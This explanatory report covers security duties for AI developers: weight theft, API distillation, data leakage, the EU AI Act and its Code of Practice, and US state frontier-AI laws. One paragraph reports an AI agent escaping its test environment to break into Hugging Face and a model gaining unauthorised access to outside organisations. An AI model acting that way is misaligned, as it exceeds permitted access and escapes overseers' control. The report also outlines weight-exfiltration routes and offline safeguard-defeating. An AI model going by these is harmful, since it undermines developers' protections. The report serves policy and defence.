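# Encryption and access controls required of AI developers: laws, codes and standards

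## Model weights, data and APIs, and how they are stolen or leaked

Organisations ordinarily use encryption and access controls to keep digital information from people who have no right to it. Encryption makes data unreadable without the right key, and access controls limit which people and programs can reach it. Since the mid-2020s, lawmakers and standards bodies have applied both to AI developers, whose most valuable property is often a single set of files. Some of these duties are statutory, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, while others come from voluntary codes and technical standards. Several also cover plans for recovery after an attack. The assets they protect differ considerably, so a safeguard that works well for one can be useless for another.

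### How training produces the weights

A modern general-purpose AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing nodes that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between nodes has a strength, its weight. A node multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

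y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Engineers loosely use "weights" to mean all the numbers a model learns in training, including biases. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models uses the term "model parameters" for the same numbers.

Training sets these numbers. The developer shows the network an example, measures how wrong its output is, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats this over an enormous dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. Staff first collect and clean the data. Pre-training, the broad and expensive stage, then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with smaller datasets and human feedback, among other things teaching it to refuse harmful requests.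 Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

Training produces a file, or a set of files, full of numbers called weights. Suppose a company called Saltmarsh trains a model to assess insurance claims and sells access to it. If the model has 500 billion parameters and each takes up two bytes, the weights come to one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model without Saltmarsh's training data or consent.

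*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that many of a model's safeguards reside in its weights, so a thief could remove them and redistribute an unconstrained version. A developer that serves its own model can monitor how customers use it and cut off their access, but it has no such controls over a stolen copy.

The techniques and design know-how that make models better are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats them separately from weights. This knowledge is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can give some of it away. Encrypting a file does little to prevent that. Weights are easier to protect because a developer can at least say where they are.

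### Serving a model, and what an API exposes

After training, the developer puts the model into use, a phase called inference. A server loads the weights into its processors' memory, takes in a customer's request (the prompt), runs the calculation and sends back an answer. Customers often reach the server through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model and receive answers without holding the weights. An insurer's claims software, for example, can call Saltmarsh's API thousands of times an hour without anyone typing.

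An API therefore exposes the model's behaviour but not its weights. The developer decides how much behaviour to expose. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can interact with the model. A developer may then offer only a chat application, or an API, or an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. At the open end, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Publication cannot be reversed, because copies remain on other people's machines, and weight theft is no longer a meaningful risk for that model.

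Many current models work through a problem in intermediate steps, called reasoning traces, before they answer. A developer may hide these traces because they are valuable to anyone who wants to train a rival model. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move such traces from one model to another.

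Customers also send data to the provider in their prompts, which the model has to process in readable form. The *AI Security Overview* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, states that when the provider hosts the model, sensitive data will exist unencrypted outside the customer's own infrastructure. The provider may also log that data. OWASP adds that the provider may still protect its environment better than the customer could protect its own.

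### Encryption, keys, authentication and access control

Encryption scrambles data using a mathematical procedure and a key, which is a string of digits. The data is easy to unscramble with the key and unreadable without it. A common modern key has 256 binary digits, which allows 2²⁵⁶ possibilities (roughly 1 followed by 77 zeros), too many for any attacker to try. Thieves instead look for the key, or for a time when the data is already decrypted. The protection provided by a rule such as "encrypt the weights" therefore depends on where the keys are and who can use them.

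Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest is stored on a disk or backup tape. Data in transit is moving across a network, even if only between two machines in the same rack. Data in use is in the memory of a processor that is working on it. Encryption at rest and in transit is routine. Data in use is harder to protect because ordinary processors compute on unencrypted data, so a server that answers customers all day keeps the model's weights unencrypted in memory all day. Special hardware called a trusted execution environment can hide code and data from the rest of the machine while the processor works on them.

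Authentication verifies the identity of a person or program, for example with a password, a fingerprint or a small hardware token. Access control limits what that person or program may read, copy or change. At Saltmarsh, an engineer plugs in a token to prove her identity, and the system lets her start a training run but blocks her from copying the weights to her laptop. A sensible company grants each person only the access their task requires, a rule known as least privilege.

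An API key is a credential rather than an encryption key. It is a long password that a customer's software sends with each request, and anyone who steals it can use the service as that customer.

Encryption and access control also depend on each other. When an authorised program requests an encrypted file, the system decrypts it, so an intruder who has taken over that program, or the account of the engineer who runs it, also receives readable data. Encryption does not stop that intruder, and protection depends entirely on how narrowly the company drew the access rules.

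### Four losses

OWASP's overview distinguishes the confidentiality of a model, its training data and its users' input, and lists the ways each can be compromised. Because an attacker can get at a model either by taking the file or by imitating its answers, there are four distinct losses: theft of the model file, imitation of the model, exposure of training data and exposure of user input. News reports and legal texts tend not to separate these when they refer to "theft", "leaks" and "breaches".

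The simplest way to steal a model is to copy its weights file. Suppose an intruder takes over an engineer's account at Saltmarsh, an AI developer, and moves the one-terabyte file to rented storage overnight. Saltmarsh's own copy still works and customers notice nothing, but the intruder can now run the model indefinitely.

The standard survey of how model weights can be stolen is a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that helped to write the report, counts 38 meaningfully distinct attack vectors. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* covers break-ins to a live system through its programs, its memory or the places where it stores and transfers parameters. It also covers side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as timing. The weights are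 also exposed before the system goes live, on the machines where staff build the model.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who completely controls a server and tries to smuggle the weights out in its traffic with users. (Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights or data out of the systems meant to hold them.) The weights' large size and the predictability of a language model's normal output, which is mostly text, help the defender, but users expect to make an extremely large number of calls every day, which gives the attacker more traffic to use. In a rough calculation for Saltmarsh, a 500-word answer takes up about three kilobytes, so one terabyte would need some 330 million answers. A service that sends out ten million answers a day would reach that number in about a month.

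According to Bengio and colleagues, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Thefts may still have occurred, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the victim may never notice. A company that does discover a theft also has reasons not to disclose it.

A rival can also copy a model's abilities through the API without accessing the file. It might open several hundred accounts with Saltmarsh, submit two million made-up claims that look like ordinary customer requests, and train its own model on the answers. That model would have different weights but assess claims in much the same way.

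Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely and legitimately do this with their own models. It can take little data. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems, but they also note that distillation needs an existing model to learn from, so it cannot directly advance the frontier. A related technique, model extraction, uses queries to recover a model's weights or other non-public properties. Terminology varies between sources. OWASP uses "model exfiltration" to mean copying a model through normal use, which most other writers would not call exfiltration.

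Governments are in dispute over this kind of copying. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models over millions of interactions, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. It is less clear how much the companies gain from copying. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that companies that build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the models they produce, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

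Training data can leak in two ways. Saltmarsh trained its model on three million real claim files, and an intruder might copy the database. A customer might also ask the model for a sample letter and get back a real claimant's name and diagnosis, because the model had memorised that file. This second kind of leak can happen without a break-in, even if the database is always encrypted.

An attacker can also learn about a model's training data without getting the model to recite it. In a membership inference attack, OWASP explains, someone feeds a person's details into the model and studies its output for signs that the person was in the training data. If the model was trained on the records of one hospital's cancer patients, confirming that someone was in the data would reveal that they were a cancer patient there.

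The last kind of loss is the exposure of what users type and the answers they get back. Saltmarsh rents its servers from a hosting firm that logs requests for debugging, and an intruder at that firm reads a month of questions from claims adjusters, including medical details. Saltmarsh's weights and training data are untouched, but the breach harms its customers and their policyholders.

Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others, suffered two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists credentials, billing records and datasets among what the attackers took or reached. One affected customer was Notion, which makes software for shared documents and whose users may never have heard of Fireworks. The attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, according to *Notion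 Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026).

One of these losses can lead to another. Someone who steals the weights can run the model and query it for memorised training data as often as they like, without an API's rate limits or monitoring. Someone who distils the model, by contrast, still lacks the original weights. Stolen weights do not contain the request log, unless the company has used its customers' prompts for further training. Those prompts are then part of the training data, so keeping them confidential also depends on how well the training data is protected.

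### Which safeguard could bear on which loss

Laws and standards draw on a fairly short list of safeguards. *Critical AI Security Guidelines*, from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommends protecting weights by encrypting model files at rest and using trusted execution environments, in addition to traditional access controls. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends that developers treat training data, test data, parameters and technical documentation as sensitive, and protect them with measures including encryption and staff screening. API restrictions include limits on the number of requests, customer identity checks and filters on model outputs. Recovery planning covers keeping backups, replacing stolen credentials and notifying the people affected.

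Recovery does not fit well with the other measures, because a backup can restore a file that an attacker has destroyed or corrupted but cannot retrieve a stolen or leaked copy. For all four losses, recovery can at best limit what happens next.

In the table, "could" means that the safeguard acts on a route by which the loss occurs, and "partly" means that it leaves an important route open. These ratings are starting hypotheses, to be tested against evidence on whether each safeguard stops a capable thief and whether any law requires it in a form that would stop one.

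| Loss | Encryption | Internal access control | API restriction | Recovery planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of the weights file | Partly: the file is readable while the model runs | Could | Partly: can slow smuggling through answers | After the fact: replace credentials, restore damaged files |
| Copying of abilities through the API | No: the customer receives readable answers | No: the copyist is a customer | Could | After the fact: close accounts |
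| Leakage of training data | Partly: protects the stored dataset, not what the model recites | Partly: same gap | Partly: can filter recited data, does not protect the stored dataset | After the fact: notify people, withdraw or retrain the model |
| Leakage of prompts and answers | Partly: the model must process readable text | Could, if the hosting firm applies it too | Partly: keeps customers out of one another's records | After the fact: notify people, replace credentials |

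## The European duty to protect models

In the European Union, the duty to protect a model's weights comes from a single clause of the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Point (d) of *Article 55* requires providers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for every general-purpose AI model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure. A provider is, broadly, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever it is based. The clause does not mention weights, encryption or access controls, and does not define "adequate".

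### What the Act covers

Article 55 applies only to models that meet two conditions. The model must be general-purpose, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It must also carry systemic risk, which is a risk specific to the most capable models and large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers usually estimate that number with a rule of thumb:

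C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Saltmarsh's claims model has 500 billion parameters, so it would cross the threshold at about 3.3 trillion tokens. Even then, the model would probably stay outside Article 55 because it does only one job. If Saltmarsh also trained a general-purpose assistant of the same size on ten trillion tokens, the training would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold, and the duty would apply.

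Recital 115 of the EU AI Act gives some idea of what the legislators meant by cybersecurity. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which impose no duties. Providers should consider accidental leakage of the model, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. The recital suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" through measures that include security policies, technical solutions, and cyber and physical access controls. It does not name encryption, though encryption would count as a technical solution.

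The recital clearly covers copying the weights file, which is model theft, and it covers training data under "data sets". It is less clear whether it covers imitating a model through its API, since the person copying the model is a customer. The recital does not mention users' prompts, whose protection depends mainly on data protection law.

Article 15 separately requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. A system is a finished product built around one or more models, and it is high-risk because of its use, whatever the size of the model inside. If Saltmarsh sold software that set individual customers' health insurance premiums, that software would be high-risk. The attacks listed in Article 15 are mostly forms of tampering, such as poisoned training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes, but it also mentions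 "confidentiality attacks", the part relevant to theft and leakage.

### Dates, enforcers and fines

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before many of those requirements would have started to apply. It did not change the date for general-purpose models.

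| | Article 55(1)(d) | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk AI systems |
| Applies from | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Mostly national authorities; the AI Office where one company makes both the system and its general-purpose model, with exceptions |
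| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The same, but whichever is lower for small and mid-sized companies |

High-risk systems put on the market before the date the rules start to apply to them have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

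The duty applied to general-purpose models for a year before anyone could enforce it. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a client alert from the American law firm WSGR, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million, while a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

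A provider with poor security can be in breach of the Act even if nothing has been stolen. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that has infringed the Act intentionally or negligently, so a fine after a theft would depend on whether the protection had been adequate rather than on the theft itself.

In its account of the new powers, the European Commission also places several measures ahead of fines. Its first choice is a technical compliance dialogue, a discussion between the AI Office and a provider. If that fails, it can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require security improvements, or have a provider restrict or withdraw the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may then make binding. A weak security programme could therefore lead to a negotiated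 improvement plan without a formal finding of infringement.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the Office. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity among the subjects.

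The Office has a small staff for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it has 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 who work on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigned for early use of the enforcement powers, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

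Two incidents in the summer of 2026 have raised the question of how far the duty extends. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission is investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office sent formal requests after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover models still in testing.

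Neither incident was a theft of weights, but the lawyers' argument matters for theft too. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If this exclusion takes every unreleased model out of Article 55, the duty does not protect a developer's newest weights, which a thief would probably want most, until the model is launched.

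The Act's text gives good reasons to doubt that reading. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and recital 115 calls for protection along the entire model lifecycle, though it adds "if appropriate". The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, but they do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority over what the Act means.

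### How the Code of Practice fills in the duty

Most of the detail comes from the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under Commitment 6 of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories commit to protecting their models so that the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft are acceptable. The commitment covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release, so for signatories the Code largely closes the gap that the research exclusion might leave.

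A signatory first writes a Security Goal naming the attackers its security is meant to stop. The goal must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. It must also take account of what the company's models can do now and what it expects them to do later. Saltmarsh might name criminal gangs and malicious employees but leave out foreign intelligence services, which could be reasonable for a middling model. A developer near the frontier would struggle to argue that it expected no state to target it.

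The company then adopts measures that meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix has five headings: general security mitigations, protection of unreleased model parameters, hardening of interface access to unreleased model parameters, insider threats, and security assurance. The specific requirements for encryption, protecting weights while a processor uses them, and staff access are all in this appendix.

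Appendix 4 pairs mitigation objectives, which the company must achieve, with measures that are one way to achieve them. For example, if an objective is to keep intruders off the company network and the listed measure is a particular login check, Saltmarsh may use a different check that keeps intruders out equally well, but it may not drop the objective. It may also phase in its measures as the model becomes more capable.

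A company that sets its own security goal could set it low. The Code limits this mainly by requiring disclosure to the regulator. Before a signatory places a model on the market, it gives the AI Office a Model Report with its Security Goal, its security measures, an explanation of how they meet the goal, and a justification for every substitute measure. The report also includes any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, and can challenge a goal that looks too modest. The Office has a few dozen people to read these reports, so it will have to choose which ones to challenge.

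### The minimum level that disappeared

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, left companies less freedom by committing signatories to meet at least SL3 on RAND's five-level scale, or an equivalent, and to go higher where the risk justified it. A developer at SL3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, but not the operations of capable states.

The final text contains no such minimum. It still cites RAND's report, but only as an example of the "relevant international standards or other relevant guidance" with which a company compares its measures in the Model Report.

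The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting did not explain this change in the statement that accompanied the final chapter. They wrote only that the work had required difficult trade-offs and faced "challenging legal constraints". The most likely constraint is the statute. Article 55 requires adequate protection and Article 56 requires the measures in a code to be proportionate to the risks, so a fixed level for every model above the compute threshold could have looked like a new obligation. The chairs also expected the threshold to cover hundreds of models within a few years, although they had drafted for about 5 to 15 providers. SL3 would be an expensive minimum for a company whose model is far from the frontier.

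The change is smaller than it looks in one respect, because every Security Goal still has to cover non-state attackers and insiders, roughly the people SL3 is meant to stop. But outside reviewers lose a common standard. RAND describes the security that each level calls for, and a reviewer could compare a company with that description. Under the final Code, the reviewer has to start from a goal in the company's own words, and two companies that both name "insiders" may make very different assumptions about how hard an insider will try.

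### Does following the Code create a presumption?

Under Article 55(2), a provider "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The next sentence provides that compliance with a harmonised standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity" as far as the standard covers the obligation. A regulator must treat a company with that presumption as compliant unless it can prove otherwise. Commentators sometimes write that signatories of the Code also enjoy the presumption, but Article 55(2) does not support that claim.

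Samwald, Bengio and colleagues take the same view in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, stating among its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". In recital 41 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council remove most of the remaining doubt by stating that codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". For that reason, they also withdrew the Commission's power to approve a code by an implementing act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

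Signing still has practical benefits. The Code gives a company and the AI Office a common list to work through, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account commitments made in codes of practice when it sets a fine. But the Commission can still conclude that a signatory protected its model inadequately even though it followed Commitment 6.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. It creates the presumption of conformity once the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, have been preparing one on the cybersecurity of AI systems under the draft number prEN 18282. This and the other standards for high-risk systems are late, and in July 2026 the legislators gave the delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

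The Commission's request to the two organisations concerned high-risk systems, so the draft prEN 18282 offers a way to comply with Article 15. Even when finished, it will not settle what Article 55 requires. No comparable standard is in prospect for developers of general-purpose models, so the Code is the most detailed official account of their duty.

A high-risk system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection Article 15 requires. This rule comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Omnibus repeats it in the AI Act.

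### A provider that did not sign

Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission. Soares names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI, listed as X in her article, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Commitment 6. Meta did not sign. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developer, although Chinese companies make the strongest downloadable models.

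A company that does not sign the Code has the same statutory duty. Under Article 55(2) it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. If Saltmarsh does not sign, it need not write a Security Goal or work through Appendix 4, but it has to persuade the AI Office in another way that its protection is adequate, and the obvious comparison is with what signatories do. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. Mätzler found a similar expectation in the August requests, that providers should have signed or be complying with the Code's three chapters in another way.

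A company that refuses to sign the Code therefore has more freedom to choose its methods and avoids some paperwork, but it must meet the same standard of protection, at least on paper. A less obvious disadvantage is that the exemptions in Commitment 6 are terms of the Code, so a company that hasn't signed can use them only as arguments.

### A model whose weights are later published

Signatories have to protect a model until its parameters are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". If Saltmarsh finishes its assistant in January and publishes the weights in June, it has to protect them for those five months. This matters because someone who stole the weights in February could use them before the public can, and because Saltmarsh might find a dangerous ability in testing and cancel the release.

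Other parts of the Code govern the decision to publish. A signatory may make a model available only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. A published systemic-risk model remains subject to the rest of Article 55, and the developer must still protect related models that it hasn't published. If Saltmarsh publishes the base model but keeps a stronger, specially trained version for paying customers, it has to keep protecting the stronger version's parameters, which are separate from those of the base model.

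Commitment 6 does not specify who must make the parameters available. If a thief posts Saltmarsh's weights on a public site, the commitment therefore seems to end for that model, just as it would after a deliberate release. That would not excuse the poor security that allowed the leak. If the thief instead sells the file to a single buyer, the weights are not publicly available and Saltmarsh must keep protecting its own copy.

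### A closed model weaker than a downloadable one

A model is exempt from all of Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Suppose Saltmarsh keeps its assistant's weights private, and another company publishes the weights of a more capable model. From that day, Saltmarsh no longer has to apply the security measures in Commitment 6 to its assistant. The same exemption covers any other developer's model that is less capable than the published one.

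Article 55 contains no such exemption, and a voluntary code cannot change the law, so Saltmarsh must still provide adequate protection. It would presumably argue that minimal protection is adequate when a thief could download a better model for free. That argument should carry weight because the Commission has endorsed the Code. Data protection law still applies to any personal data in the company's training sets and logs.

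The argument for the exemption is that a criminal gains nothing by breaking into Saltmarsh to steal a model worse than one already available to download. Commitment 6 addresses systemic risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks, and the theft would not add to them. Strong security is also expensive, and an overstretched AI Office does better to spend its time on models whose theft would give people new abilities. The exemption also partly achieves the narrower scope that the chairs wanted when they warned about the compute threshold.

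The difficulty is that the exemption now takes effect quickly, because the best downloadable models trail the frontier by only some months. If that gap stays at L months, a new model that is d months behind the frontier when it is finished is covered for about L − d months. With a gap of six months, a model at the frontier is covered for six months and a model four months behind for two. With that gap, a developer that is always more than six months behind has no duties under Commitment 6, even if its models are far above the compute threshold.

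The exemption matters less for the leading developers than one would expect from the arithmetic. They store this year's model and next year's on much the same systems, so removing their security each time an old model becomes exempt would be impractical. The exemption matters more for developers behind them. A company that has never had to build a serious security programme may train a model more capable than the downloadable ones, and it would then have only weeks to build a programme that usually takes much longer.

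A stolen model may also do harm even if it is second-rate. A thief can study the weights offline to find inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, then use those inputs against the service that Saltmarsh's customers still rely on. A different model that the thief could download, even a better one, is less useful for that purpose.

Whether a model is exempt can depend on how its capabilities are compared with a rival's, and Commitment 6 refers simply to "capabilities". Saltmarsh's assistant might be worse than a downloadable rival at mathematics, coding and conversation, but better at biology because the rival's developer removed dangerous material from its training data. The assistant would be exempt if the two were compared by average score, even though it would be the best model a thief could get for the one ability that would worry a bioweapons expert. The Code's recitals favour a stricter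 comparison, since they require signatories to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. On that reading, a model is exempt only if some downloadable model matches or beats it in every ability that could cause systemic harm. A provider that preferred the average score could still point to the exemption's plain wording.

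## American laws that ask for a security plan

A security law can require a developer to protect its weights to some standard or to tell the public how it protects them. Under a duty to protect, a regulator can act when the protection is too weak. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes such a duty, though its standard of "adequate" protection may be loose. Under a duty to publish, the developer breaks the law if it publishes nothing or lies and, in stricter versions, if it departs from what it published.

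California, New York and Illinois have all chosen the stricter version of the duty to publish. No general federal statute covers the security of model weights, but federal law addresses it indirectly through consumer protection and defence contracts. An export rule also applied for a few months in 2025.

### One clause in three states

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, followed by New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note from the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as sharing a core template.

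California, New York and Illinois each require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. Those are risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten topics, the seventh of which is the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. That wording is identical in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a public database of AI laws, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

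The duty applies only to a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The threshold for operations is ten times the EU's, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Saltmarsh's assistant is large enough for the EU's duty, but the American acts would not apply to it unless Saltmarsh trained it on more than 33 trillion tokens, over three times as many as Saltmarsh used.

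The revenue test leaves out a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold very little, even if its model is among the best in the world. Such a company must publish a short transparency report on each model it deploys, but it need not explain how it protects the weights. Hosting firms are also not covered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company that only hosts, licenses or builds on other people's models is not a frontier developer. A host may hold a complete copy of a model's weights, so the developer would have to use a contract to require the host to protect them.

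| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What it must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Techniques named for protecting weights | None | None | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
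| Who can sue for it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

None of the acts mentions encryption, access controls or any other technique for protecting weights. A developer must explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice into its framework, but it can choose which ones to follow and how closely. New York's wording is a little more demanding, because a detailed account of how a company "handles" a topic should describe something it does, whereas a company can "approach" a topic just by stating an intention.

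The acts do not define "unreleased" either. If the word describes the weights, Saltmarsh's weights remain unreleased for as long as nobody outside the company can download them, even if its assistant has thousands of customers. If it describes the model, Saltmarsh could drop the topic from its framework on the day the assistant went on sale. This second reading makes little sense as policy, because the weights are still worth stealing after the launch. The acts also have a defined term, "deploy", for making a model available to customers, and the legislators did not use it here. But a developer that wanted to disclose less could argue for the second reading until a court ruled against it.

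On either reading, the clause covers only one of the four losses, the copying of the weights file. It does not cover distilling a model through its API, because that transfers no weights. Nor does it mention training data, customers' prompts or engineers' know-how.

### Whether Illinois requires safeguards

Lawyers and journalists often describe these acts as if they required developers to be secure. For example, Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that from 1 January 2027 the Illinois act requires developers "to adopt cybersecurity safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorized access".

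From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state giving its ownership and contact details, but the duty to have a framework does not start until a year later.

The Illinois act requires a developer to publish its framework, implement it and comply with it. A company that wrote "we take no measures to protect our weights" would probably violate the act, since the framework is supposed to describe practices that secure them. In effect, a developer must have some safeguards. But the act sets no minimum level for them, and the attorney general cannot sue a company for having poor safeguards. Illinois also adds a yearly outside audit of whether the developer has complied with the section on frameworks, but that section contains no minimum level of security either.

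### How a published plan becomes binding

The state acts list a company's failure to comply with its own framework among the violations that carry a penalty. This makes the company's plan for protecting its files legally binding. Normally, a company could depart from such a plan without breaking any law.

Suppose Saltmarsh has grown large enough for the acts to cover it, and it promises in its framework that two people will approve every copy of the weights. If one engineer then makes a copy alone to meet a deadline, Saltmarsh has broken the law, even if she deletes the copy an hour later and nobody steals anything. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the lapse was dangerous, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

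A second rule bars a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework. If Saltmarsh's chief executive knew about the engineer but announced that two people had approved every copy, that would be a separate violation. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

Under SB 53, a developer can change its plan without anyone's permission. It must publish any material modification and a justification within 30 days, but no one has to accept the justification. For example, a company could replace a two-person rule with a one-person rule, give efficiency as the reason, and then follow the new version.

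The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any developer the acts cover, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The maximum under the AI Act is 3%. New York first passed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but the legislature cut them in a 2026 amendment, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. The total fine depends heavily on how courts count violations, which the acts do not specify. If Saltmarsh breaks its two-person rule 200 times, a court could count that as one violation or 200.

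### Federal law against deceptive practices

A published promise can also bind a developer in states with no AI law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a practice as deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive.

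The FTC has long applied this law to claims about encryption. In 2020 it accused Zoom, the video-call company, of advertising end-to-end encryption, which should let only the people in a call decrypt it, while holding keys that could have given Zoom access to meetings. Zoom settled and agreed to run a security programme under outside review. The case arose because Zoom had told customers it offered end-to-end encryption, which federal law did not require it to do.

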